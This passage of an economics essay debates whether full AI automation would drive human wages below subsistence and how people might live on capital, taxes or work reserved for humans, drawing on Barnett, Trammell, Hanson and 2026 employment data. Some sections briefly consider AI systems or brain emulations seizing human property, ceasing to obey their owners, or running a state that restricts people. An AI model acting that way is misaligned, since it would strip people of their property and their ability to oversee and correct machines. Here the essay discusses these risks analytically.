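The clerical worker in the previous section could earn at most a tenth of the price of an AI hour. If that price falls to $2, she can earn at most 20 cents an hour, even though she keeps her comparative advantage in files.

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has only a fixed number of jobs. Barnett accepts that people could find jobs, because someone can always "create" one for a person who will work for a low enough wage, or for nothing. But he disputes that the job must pay enough to live on.

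The theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by specialising and trading than by producing everything themselves. But a worker without land or tools could produce almost nothing alone. A wage of twenty cents an hour may be better than that and still not buy enough food. Smith's forecast of high wages doesn't contradict this, because it depends on limits on the total amount of AI as well as on comparative advantage.

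### Whether the economy can multiply everything it needs

Restrepo and Barnett agree that a person would earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, but they disagree about how this limit changes as machines multiply. In the final state of Restrepo's economy, a thousandfold increase in compute leaves the limit unchanged. If we add a fixed amount of land that receives 10% of income, the same increase cuts the limit in half.

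In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argues that with constant returns, wages needn't fall even if robots can do every job a person can. Many people assume that nobody will hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the same job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell replies that the kilowatt-hour can now produce a lot of valuable goods, so the owner of the power plant can charge a lot for it. Doubling the number of robots and the amount of equipment would be like doubling a country's population along with its factories. But if natural resources don't double as well, each worker has fewer of them to work with.

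The effect on wages also depends on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or whether human work remains slightly different. Trammell's results assume that technology doesn't otherwise make people more or less productive:

| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines are perfect substitutes | Human work remains slightly different |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages fall | wages could rise or fall |
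| doubles | wages could rise or fall | wages rise |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Barnett's forecast belongs in the upper left. In a comment under the essay, he wrote that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Another reader objected that Barnett presents the outcome as likely, while Trammell presents it as the product of an unusual combination of conditions. Barnett replied that he finds the conditions fairly plausible, and that Trammell either finds them less plausible or chose not to judge.

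The evidence suggests that today's economy has nearly constant returns to labour and capital. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5% and see no appreciable rise. At 5%, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages by 29%, and a millionfold increase would halve them. They also note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, and that the crust contains rare-earth metals almost everywhere in low concentrations.

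But that margin looks much smaller at the growth rates these models predict. Energy use would take 430 years to match the sunlight reaching the ground if it grew by 2% a year, but only 47 years if it grew by 20%. The low resource share may not last either. Trammell and Korinek suggest that it has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same resources. If those improvements ended and nothing could replace the scarce resource, its share would eventually approach 100%, and wages would fall much further than the exponents above imply. This fits Barnett's second period, although it doesn't make that period start any sooner.

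Barnett's conclusion depends just as much on perfect substitution. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. An elasticity of 20 means that if human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine work, employers use about 20% less of it relative to machines. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, if resources receive 5% of income and technology improves only machines, wages fall only when the elasticity is above 20. Below that, human work is different enough from machine work that a growing stock of machines makes human work more valuable. Barnett's argument is therefore much weaker if people keep even a modest advantage that machines can't copy.

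### How wages could fall without a shortage of land

Trammell also shows that wages can fall even with constant returns and no fixed factor. Suppose firms can use capital either as robots that work alone or as equipment for human workers. If robots become more productive, owners will move capital out of equipment and into robots until both uses earn the same return. Suppose also that equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work. If robots become four times as productive, each worker ends up with an eighth as much equipment and half the wage. To keep wages level, workers' own productivity would have to grow half as fast as the robots' productivity. The walled-off workers in the previous section faced a similar problem when the rent on their computers went up.

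An older theorem gives more reason for optimism. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on an economics blog, presents a paper showing that new technology should raise average wages if investment goods, such as machinery, get cheaper relative to consumer goods. The paper also reports data that support this condition. When machinery gets cheaper, it costs less to equip each worker. In Trammell's example, however, equipment doesn't get cheaper relative to other goods, and its owners demand a higher return because they could earn one from robots. To tell which case applies, we would have to track what a firm pays to equip a worker, including the return the equipment's owners require.

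### Barnett's odds and what he has written since

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. His equation doesn't produce these figures, and he doesn't specify whether he means the average wage or nearly everyone's. The first figure, which he considers somewhat low, reflects his hope that technology will keep human work valuable for a while. He also allows for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to hire people, and he expects people to hesitate before trusting AI with management and government, which would preserve some human work for a time.

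He repeated the general forecast nine months later, without probabilities. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level". They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making the result look attractive.

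Trammell, who had become Epoch AI's Head of Economics by June 2026, predicted in his interview with Patel that people will keep finding new machine-made things to buy, so work that only humans can do will receive a negligible share of spending. This forecast is about the labour share, and even a tiny share of an enormous economy could pay high wages.

Barnett's odds apply only to wages, and he is broadly optimistic about human welfare. He and his colleagues expect most people to become much richer as their wages collapse, because they would live on investments, rents and government payments instead.

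## The case that people live as owners and clients rather than as workers

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made much the same forecast as Barnett and his colleagues. He predicted that cheap copies of human minds would push wages down while total wealth rose. People would then matter to the economy as owners of its capital and as clients who decide how to spend the returns.

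### Hanson's economy of copied minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He calls this model an emulation, or *em*. It starts with the scanned person's memories and habits of mind, and copying it takes only spare hardware. A firm that needs a million lawyers can train one em and make a million copies.

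Most ems run much faster than people, typically 1,000 times as fast. At that speed, an em does forty hours of work in under two and a half minutes. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a given piece of work costs about the same whether a fast em or a slow one does it.

Ems' wages depend on how cheaply they can be copied. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware for a year of legal work costs $1,000 and training a lawyer costs $1 million. With 100,000 copies, training adds $10 to the cost of each, and competition pushes the yearly wage down to little more than $1,010. Skilled ems no longer earn much extra, because firms can copy the best lawyer as easily as the worst.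 Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers had scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs.

People can't live on such wages. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Hanson said that all humans would have to retire quickly but would be rich as a group, and would get richer fast. They would start out owning everything the em economy grows from, including land, shares, bonds and patents. Ems would crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, at least for a while.

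Hanson's working assumption is that this economy doubles every month. If an investment fund grew at the same rate, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year, but a person with no savings would still have nothing. Monthly doubling is the part of the book critics find hardest to believe. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, puts the chance of it at one in a million even if ems arrive, because faster growth runs into more obstacles, such as zoning rules and scarce materials. Slower growth would make the owners rich later, but it wouldn't help people without assets.

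### What carries over to other AI

Hanson's scenario concerns emulated human brains ("ems"), not AI in general. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which would leave plenty of work for ems. It now looks unlikely that ems will arrive that early, since language models have advanced quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain.

But his argument about wages doesn't depend on brains, because a company can copy any AI model and spread the training cost over all the copies. Competition would then push the price of the work towards the cost of the hardware. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reached a similar result for thinking machines in general. Wages rise at first and can fall later, as in the models that Trammell and Korinek review.

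People could also earn income from property in an economy run by ordinary AI systems instead of ems, if the law still protects that property. Owners might keep more of the proceeds, since ems collect wages and an ordinary AI system doesn't. But Hanson's account of why ems would leave people's property alone doesn't apply to these systems. He hopes that ems would share legal and financial systems with people, have close ties to them, and worry about their own savings in retirement. An AI system built from scratch might share the legal system but have no personal ties to its shareholders.

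### Whether people who own most of the wealth are marginal

Hanson and Caplan agreed about human incomes years before the book came out. In his 2011 Econlib account of their conversation, Caplan writes that wages would fall to subsistence for both people and robots, because intelligent machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Human consumption would stay well above subsistence because people would also own land, capital and "vast numbers of robots". His slogan for this was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist known for his optimism about population and resources.

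Hanson and Caplan disagreed about how to describe these people. In his book, Hanson calls them marginalised, as foragers and subsistence farmers are today. Caplan argues in his Econlib review that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge". In a later Econlib rejoinder (2016), he asks whether it makes sense to feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars themselves.

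Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that his wording came from people who dislike no longer being at the centre of the action, even when they understand that humans could own most of the em world "for a while". He made a stronger point in a comment under Caplan's review, asking how much control the stockholders of public companies have. A shareholder who can't follow what the managers are doing may own a company without running it. Caplan's argument therefore depends on agents staying loyal to owners much slower than they are, and whether they would is a separate question.

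Caplan thought Hanson's future would be dangerous for owners because ems live through many generations in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains 1,000 em years, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is 18%, which is still far too high for owners to retire securely. Hanson answered that he had offered a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two.

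However, Caplan doesn't expect the seizure to happen, because he thinks employers would choose to copy the most docile workers. In his short assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), he says people will remain in charge as long as AI systems are "psychologically robot-like".

### Capital that no longer needs workers

Even if people keep all the property, some own far more than others. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make this gap grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to rise through the generations because the rich save more and get higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process.

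Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so returns fall as owners accumulate capital, while wages rise because each worker has better equipment. If owners double their capital and the return drops from 10% to 4%, their total income falls by a fifth. The evidence mostly supports this account. A review that Trammell and Patel cite covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and finds that, at least for the United States, capital does not easily replace labour.

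If robots can do the work, capital can supply its own labour, so the return on capital no longer has to fall as capital accumulates. Owners who double their capital roughly double their income. The share of all income that goes to capital, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%. Trammell and Patel don't claim that people would be unable to work, or even that wages would be low, since labour's share can shrink while wages hold steady or rise.

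Saving also has a much larger effect on wealth when returns don't fall. Two owners might each start with $1 million and live only on the returns, with one saving 90% of her income and the other 50% of his. At a 20% return, her wealth would grow by 18% a year and his by 10%.

| Return per year | Wealth after 30 years, saving 90% | Wealth after 30 years, saving 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.7 million | $2.1 million | 1.8 |
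| 20% | $143 million | $17 million | 8.2 |

At first he spends $100,000 a year and she spends $20,000, but after about 23 years she spends more than he does. A third person with $50,000 would earn $10,000 a year at the same return. If this person needs all of it to live on, they save nothing and still have $50,000 after 30 years. The most frugal owner started with 20 times as much as this person and ends with nearly 2,900 times as much.

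The gap could grow even if everyone saved at the same rate, because the rich have access to better investments. Many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. Today a founder without inherited money can become richer than people who inherited fortunes, but that will no longer be possible once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to bring modern equipment to workers who don't yet use it.

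Some assets also benefit more than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. A modest house contributes nothing to making robots or running a data centre, and Trammell and Patel doubt that future billionaires will compete for it. Its owner has a place to live, which matters a lot if she loses her wage, but she may not have a growing income.

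High saving also limits people's role as clients. If the owners who save 90% of their income end up with most of the wealth, only about a tenth of the income from that wealth pays for things people want now, and the rest pays for more robots and factories. The economy would still exist to serve human clients, at least in theory, but most companies would sell to other companies.

### Whether labour's share really falls to nothing

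Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. A rise from 30% to 70% would transform the economy, but workers would still earn a substantial part of the total. If output per person grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, the average wage would be five times as high.

Albrecht describes two ways labour's share of income could reach zero. In one, machines are perfect substitutes for people, which he says would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, however, people whom machines can replace perfectly still earn a wage equal to the value of the compute needed to do their work, so their share of income vanishes only if compute keeps growing.

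The other way is for capital to grow without end. Investors will keep adding capital only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and rewards them for saving. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, the return before depreciation has to stay above 33% forever. Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete. Once the return falls below the required level, owners stop adding capital, and labour keeps some share of income.

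Obsolescence probably matters less than this suggests. A chip that loses value because a better one came out still computes as much as before, and the same money now buys more computing. If chips stopped improving, they would also stop losing value this way. Albrecht's remark that scarce land would also lower returns is harder to answer, and Barnett's long-run argument relies on the same scarcity. If land did become scarce, much of the income would go to landowners instead of workers.

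### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, and call it "essentially the only way" to stop extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as the economy still needs them.

Suppose savers insist on a return of 4% after tax. Without a tax, companies add equipment until the last machine earns 4%. If the government taxes returns at 50%, the last machine has to earn 8%, so companies stop sooner. Each worker then has less equipment, produces less and earns less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it. In this model, the wages lost in the long run exceed the tax collected, so workers as a group would lose even if they received all the revenue.

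This objection is weaker if wages are already a negligible part of people's income. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel concede. In the example above, a 25% tax on capital income would reduce the growth rate of the frugal owner's wealth from 18% to 13.5%. After 30 years she would have about $45 million instead of $143 million. If recipients spent the revenue, the whole economy would also grow more slowly, and future payments would be smaller than they could have been.

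A tax on consumption avoids some of this damage. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving because it takes the same share whenever people spend. It could support people without wages, but it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. The choice of tax therefore depends on whether the aim is to give everyone a decent income or to prevent a few people from owning nearly everything.

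### Whether property law would hold

All these calculations assume that owning shares will still entitle people to something. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd that AI could become so capable "and yet still be controlled by humans" and by the property law of 2025. He thinks a loss of human control is more realistic than Trammell and Patel's scenario. If things go well, he expects abundance to change what people mean by property.

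Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes a similar objection in more detail. The essay assumes, he says, that people survive and thrive, remain the main holders of capital, can make sensible decisions about it when machines outthink them, and have their claims respected however large they become. He writes that the conclusion about inequality is "basic math" if we grant all this, but he asks why any of it should be true. For example, if the law let AI systems own property themselves, their holdings might outgrow those of human investors, which would make inequality among people a minor concern.

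He also sees a contradiction in defending the permanence of property while proposing to tax it heavily. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because governments have long taxed property while protecting it. But both require owners and their machines to obey the government. The legal system would have to be strong enough to stop anyone from seizing a pensioner's shares and to collect taxes on the largest fortunes on Earth.

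Both critics show that the forecast of people living on their capital depends on property law holding, which economic models don't establish. Neither shows that property law would fail. Hanson gives a reason to expect it to hold, which is that ems and people would share institutions and social ties, but he doesn't claim that these would last.

### People who own nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, by Trammell and Patel's figures. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the poorer half own 1%. If these proportions held in an automated economy where capital income averaged $1 million per person, all of it from such shares, the average person in the poorer half would receive $20,000 a year, and many would receive nothing.

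Ownership would still matter if AI could do everything, because robots that can build a house for anyone won't build one for a person who can't pay, unless somebody decides that they should. Thompson suggests that ownership might not matter, since everyone could have everything. But as Zvi puts it, prices would fall and quality would rise, "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway". A person without wages or assets isn't a client either, since nobody has a commercial reason to supply her.

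Supporting her could be cheap in a rich enough economy. A 1% tax would pay everyone $10,000 a year if the average income were $1 million, but the same payment would take a 20% tax if the average were $50,000. So Zvi's claim that a very small tax would be enough depends on how much the economy has grown by the time wages disappear. It also depends on rents, which a reader of Caplan's 2011 post expected to soar. A payment set as a share of total income would be more likely to keep up with rents than one fixed in dollars.

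Hanson would like workers to insure themselves against automation beforehand. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he proposes splitting shares in a broad investment fund into two parts. One part becomes a full share if automation takes most jobs by a certain date, and the other becomes a full share if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first part and investors the second. If the first part of a $100 share cost $5, a worker who spent $5,000 would own $100,000 of the fund when the jobs disappeared.

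Hanson estimates that a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1% yearly risk would pay about $300 a year for insurance. At fair odds, that buys a payout of $30,000, which replaces one year's wage. To replace her wage permanently, she would need $150,000 at a 20% return, and the fair price would be $1,500 a year. At a 5% return, the fair price would be $6,000 a year. The plan could help people with spare income, but a household in debt would need someone else to buy the insurance. Hanson suggests that employers, cities or regions could do so.

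For everyone else, the state would have to provide an income. It could tax owners and pay cash to everyone, which is simple but leaves people dependent on each new budget. A public fund could hold shares and pay a dividend, giving citizens a claim on the returns that they couldn't sell. Or the government could give people capital of their own. Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership itself, partly through high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps starting with a grant at birth. They think this would keep power as well as income widely distributed. They suggest that the state may also need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because someone who spent it all might never be able to earn it back.

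Each of these requires the government to reach capital that can move abroad. Trammell and Patel show that this gets harder when returns are high. If two countries start with equal amounts of capital and investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories also wouldn't need to stay near skilled workers, so a tax haven could grow into an economic and military power that other countries couldn't pressure.

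People who no longer work would also lose the power to strike. Trammell and Patel reply that people who can cause damage can have political power even if nobody needs their labour, and that societies could find a safe way to preserve some of this power. A reader objected that a state run largely by machines would have little to fear from, say, a biological weapon, and would have good reason to restrict people who could build one. Without such leverage, as Zvi argues, support for people who own nothing is charity, and whoever controls the machines can stop paying it.

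## Whether AI can replace people in every kind of work

People would depend less on charity if some of their work kept its value no matter what machines could do. Horses are the usual example of why it may not. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling, but the work no longer covered the cost of their feed, so their owners stopped breeding them.

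Railways increased the demand for horses for decades, because passengers and freight still had to get to the station. Demand collapsed only when engines became small and cheap enough for farms and city streets. Wages can similarly rise before they fall in the models that Trammell and Korinek review.

### How people differ from horses

The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, expects people to do better than horses did. He argues that engines were close to a *perfect substitute* for horses, because they were about a hundred times better at everything horses did. A perfect substitute in his sense replaces the same number of workers at every task. To meet that definition, an AI system that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. If it could replace a thousand engineers but only two economists,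 people and AI systems could specialise, and people would produce more with AI systems around than without them.

Even people aren't perfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok cites estimates that the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers is just under 2. In the example based on Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages fell only if the elasticity between people and machines was above 20. Wages therefore wouldn't fall if AI systems were only as substitutable for people as these two groups of workers are for each other.

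But having different strengths from AI isn't enough to protect people's wages. The AI system that competed with the clerical worker had a bigger lead over her in designs than in files, so it wasn't a perfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense, yet her pay still fell with the price of an AI hour. A task would protect her if machines couldn't do it at any affordable price, or if buyers didn't want it done by a machine.

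Tabarrok accepts part of this. He writes that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises. He thinks this happened to horses, which pulled as much as ever while transport and food became so cheap that their work no longer covered their upkeep. Horses were also probably not perfect substitutes for engines. Unlike tractors, they could live on grass, recover from injuries, find their own way home and reproduce, but tractors still replaced them.

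Physical work is the most obvious candidate for work that machines can't do cheaply. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers can easily multiply ten-digit numbers but struggle to move around a cluttered room, while the opposite is true of people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's equations and concludes that labour could keep a positive share of income even if compute grew without limit. But if plumbing is bottleneck work, Restrepo's own reasoning implies that even a very expensive robot plumber will eventually be worth running. Labour's share would stay positive only if no amount of compute were enough to run the robot.

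Tabarrok says he would worry if robots improved greatly while the intelligence of AI systems stagnated, which he considers possible but unlikely. Robots would then take many jobs without producing the inventions and extra income that could raise wages. But robots could threaten plumbers' wages even without overtaking other AI, if they eventually become good and cheap enough.

Tabarrok next argues that people, unlike horses, can operate new technology. Food has become far cheaper, but farmers still earn a living because machinery such as tractors lets each of them produce much more. He expects people to keep using technology to move into higher-level work, for example from doing research to running a laboratory staffed by AI systems. This has worked so far because tractors needed drivers. If an AI system could drive the tractor and run the laboratory, the farmer would earn no more than it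 costs to have a machine drive.

Finally, unlike horses, people have money to spend. They own the AI systems, and Tabarrok expects them to spend much of the proceeds on things that other people make. He relies on Baumol's cost disease. When an industry automates, its products get cheaper, and customers spend what they save on services that still need workers. Search engines made it much quicker to look things up, and people spent the gains on restaurants and healthcare rather than on more searches.

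This argument only works while some services still need workers. Tabarrok mentions that it could fail if people spent most of their lives in virtual reality and competed for status goods that only AI systems can make. Trammell's prediction that people will keep finding new machine-made things to buy is a less exotic version of the same problem.

### How fast each side can add workers

Critics of Tabarrok's argument reply that a new AI worker takes minutes to start, while a new human worker takes about twenty years and a few hundred thousand dollars to raise. In the usual examples of comparative advantage, such as the lawyer and her assistant, the number of workers on each side is fixed. The lawyer leaves the typing to her assistant because there is only one of her. But factories could build another engine wherever one was even slightly better value than a horse.

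Tabarrok answers that over the past few centuries, workers have competed with a rapidly growing number of other people, who are about as close to perfect substitutes as possible. Wages still rose, because technology and equipment grew faster than the number of workers.

The difference is that the number of AI workers could grow much faster than a human population. A human population growing 2% a year, which is fast by historical standards, is about 50% larger after twenty years. If the number of AI workers doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and the world's AI compute has recently grown even faster. In the earlier example based on Barnett's equation, growth on that scale halved the wage even though equipment kept pace.

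Every copy of an AI system needs compute, and data centres and chip factories take years to build. The critics are right that the number of AI workers isn't fixed, but wages would still depend on how fast the supply of hardware grows compared with everything else the economy needs.

### Work that buyers want from a person

People in the United States still keep several million horses, mostly for riding, racing and shows. They keep them because they want a horse, not because horses are better than cars. Some human work could similarly survive because people want a human to do it, even if AI could do it better.

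Restrepo thinks less work would need a human touch than people suppose, because he expects compute to make up for its absence. He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. Such a system might use too much compute to be practical, but he doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have it.

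Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example of workers AI can't replace, because extra compute can't add human struggle or achievement to a machine's performance. Chess supports their argument, since people still follow tournaments between human players even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and today's programs gain little from even a strong human partner.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things that a buyer may want. A patient with an infection wants to recover, so a machine that treats him well enough can make up for its lack of warmth. A spectator wants to see what a person can do, so no machine, however good, can replace the athlete. Most care work involves both kinds of want. An old man may not mind whether a nurse or a robot changes his bandage, but he may want someone who actually cares about him to sit with him afterwards. A machine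 may be enough for that too if he only wants to feel understood.

People care about having human performers in live music and theatre, as they do in sport, but when they buy background music for an advert they mainly care about the result, as they do in medicine. These preferences can change. If robots came to look and behave like people, buyers would need some way to check that they were getting a real person, and some might stop caring.

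The law can also reserve jobs for people, even if buyers would prefer AI. Courts have human judges and juries, voters elect human legislators, and many countries allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs or represent clients in court. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) expects therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future. But he notes that top American lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, which gives clients a strong reason to use AI wherever they can. If a machine could do the work for $10, a law reserving it for people would mostly move money from clients to lawyers. A government could support people this way, but it would have to keep defending the rule against those paying the higher prices.

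*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that people would also be needed to check the work of AI systems and take legal responsibility for it, though this depends on whether people could keep up with the systems.

### How many people this could employ

If buyers insist on a person, the cost of compute no longer limits pay. Pay then depends on how much buyers spend on such work and how many people compete to do it:

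average pay = average income per person × share of income spent on human work ÷ share of people who do it

Suppose half the population does this kind of work:

| Average income per person | Share spent on human work | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1% | $1,000 |
| $50,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1% | $20,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 20% | $400,000 |

In a rich enough economy, even a small preference for human work could support many people, as long as rents and food prices rose less than incomes.

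The table assumes that people spend all their income, but the frugal owners in the previous section save 90% of theirs. If all income went to people like them and 1% of their spending went to human work, average pay in the third row would fall from $20,000 to $2,000.

The pay would not be evenly distributed either. Millions of people can watch the same football match, so sport can absorb a lot of spending while employing few players. The same spending on care employs far more people because each carer can look after only a few people at a time. But most people can learn to keep someone company, and if hundreds of millions of them lost their other jobs, they would compete for this work and drive down the pay.

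People without capital could also work for each other. A hairdresser could cut a music teacher's hair in return for piano lessons, and neither would need to sell anything to the owners of capital. But they would still need food, energy and somewhere to live, and if the owners and their machines supplied these, the group would have to sell the owners something in return.

AI systems could be customers too. An agent with a budget might pay someone to photograph a building, collect a parcel or sign a document in person. Such jobs exist because the agent has no body or no legal standing. If it lacks only a body, the pay can't stay above the cost of sending a robot, so this work is less secure than an athlete's.

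Thompson and colleagues mention another kind of demand for human work, which comes from the workers themselves. As people get richer, some look for work that lets them learn or express themselves. This could keep people working in an automated economy, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay them. If anything, it lowers wages, because people accept lower pay for work they enjoy.

### The employment record to late 2026

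The best evidence that AI is already replacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which measures how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks.

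They find no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed of five groups of occupations, it rose by about 4%. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The ratio of young workers in the exposed groups to those in the other groups therefore fell by 19%, compared with 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

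The difference comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, not from more young workers leaving or losing those jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude, Anthropic's model, to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. The researchers suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge that comes from experience.

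They call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The table shows how much the estimate depends on which other factors they account for. It compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, at firms that had been in the data since 2018.

| Adjusted for differences in | Gap (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
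| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education makes the most difference. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so without it, anything that hurt graduates in general would look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces what graduates learned at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one.

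David Deming, an economist at Harvard, blames remote work instead. He told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. The article also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. Remote work may well have made it harder for graduates to find a first job, but it explains little of the gap in the ADP data, which shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 points when the researchers adjust for it.

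Timing is a better argument against AI as the original cause. Employ America, a research group, notes that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in the Census Bureau's survey of September 2023, when recent graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. AI can explain little of what happened before firms were using it, but it could still explain why the gap in the ADP data kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

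Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (Bertheau et al., 2026) found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen since late 2022 by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. It also found that fewer contracts were ending. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau et al.) reports that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

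Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes two European studies that seem to disagree. Germany's ifo Institute found that the number of 20- to 24-year-olds with full-time jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. The rate at which people under 30 started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, a drop of 11%, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a drop of 13%. A growing share of the young people who found new jobs went into occupations that use AI heavily.

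The pattern in Canada is the reverse of the French one. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. Hiring for coding-heavy jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have overhired.

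Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations and countries, but none finds that it has reduced employment overall.

### Why these data say little about AI that can do everything

Both optimists and pessimists would expect roughly this record at this stage. Barnett expects human work to stay valuable for a while, and in Trammell and Korinek's models, wages rise while machines can do only some tasks. Stable employment in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against a later fall. Young workers' difficulties are also poor evidence that a fall is coming, since people in their thirties and forties are doing well in the same occupations.

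The statistics also lag behind changes in the systems. Tawil describes GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. That model came out in March 2026, only three months before the ADP data end. But a job involves more than well-defined tasks, so a model can do well on this test without being able to replace the professionals it is compared with.

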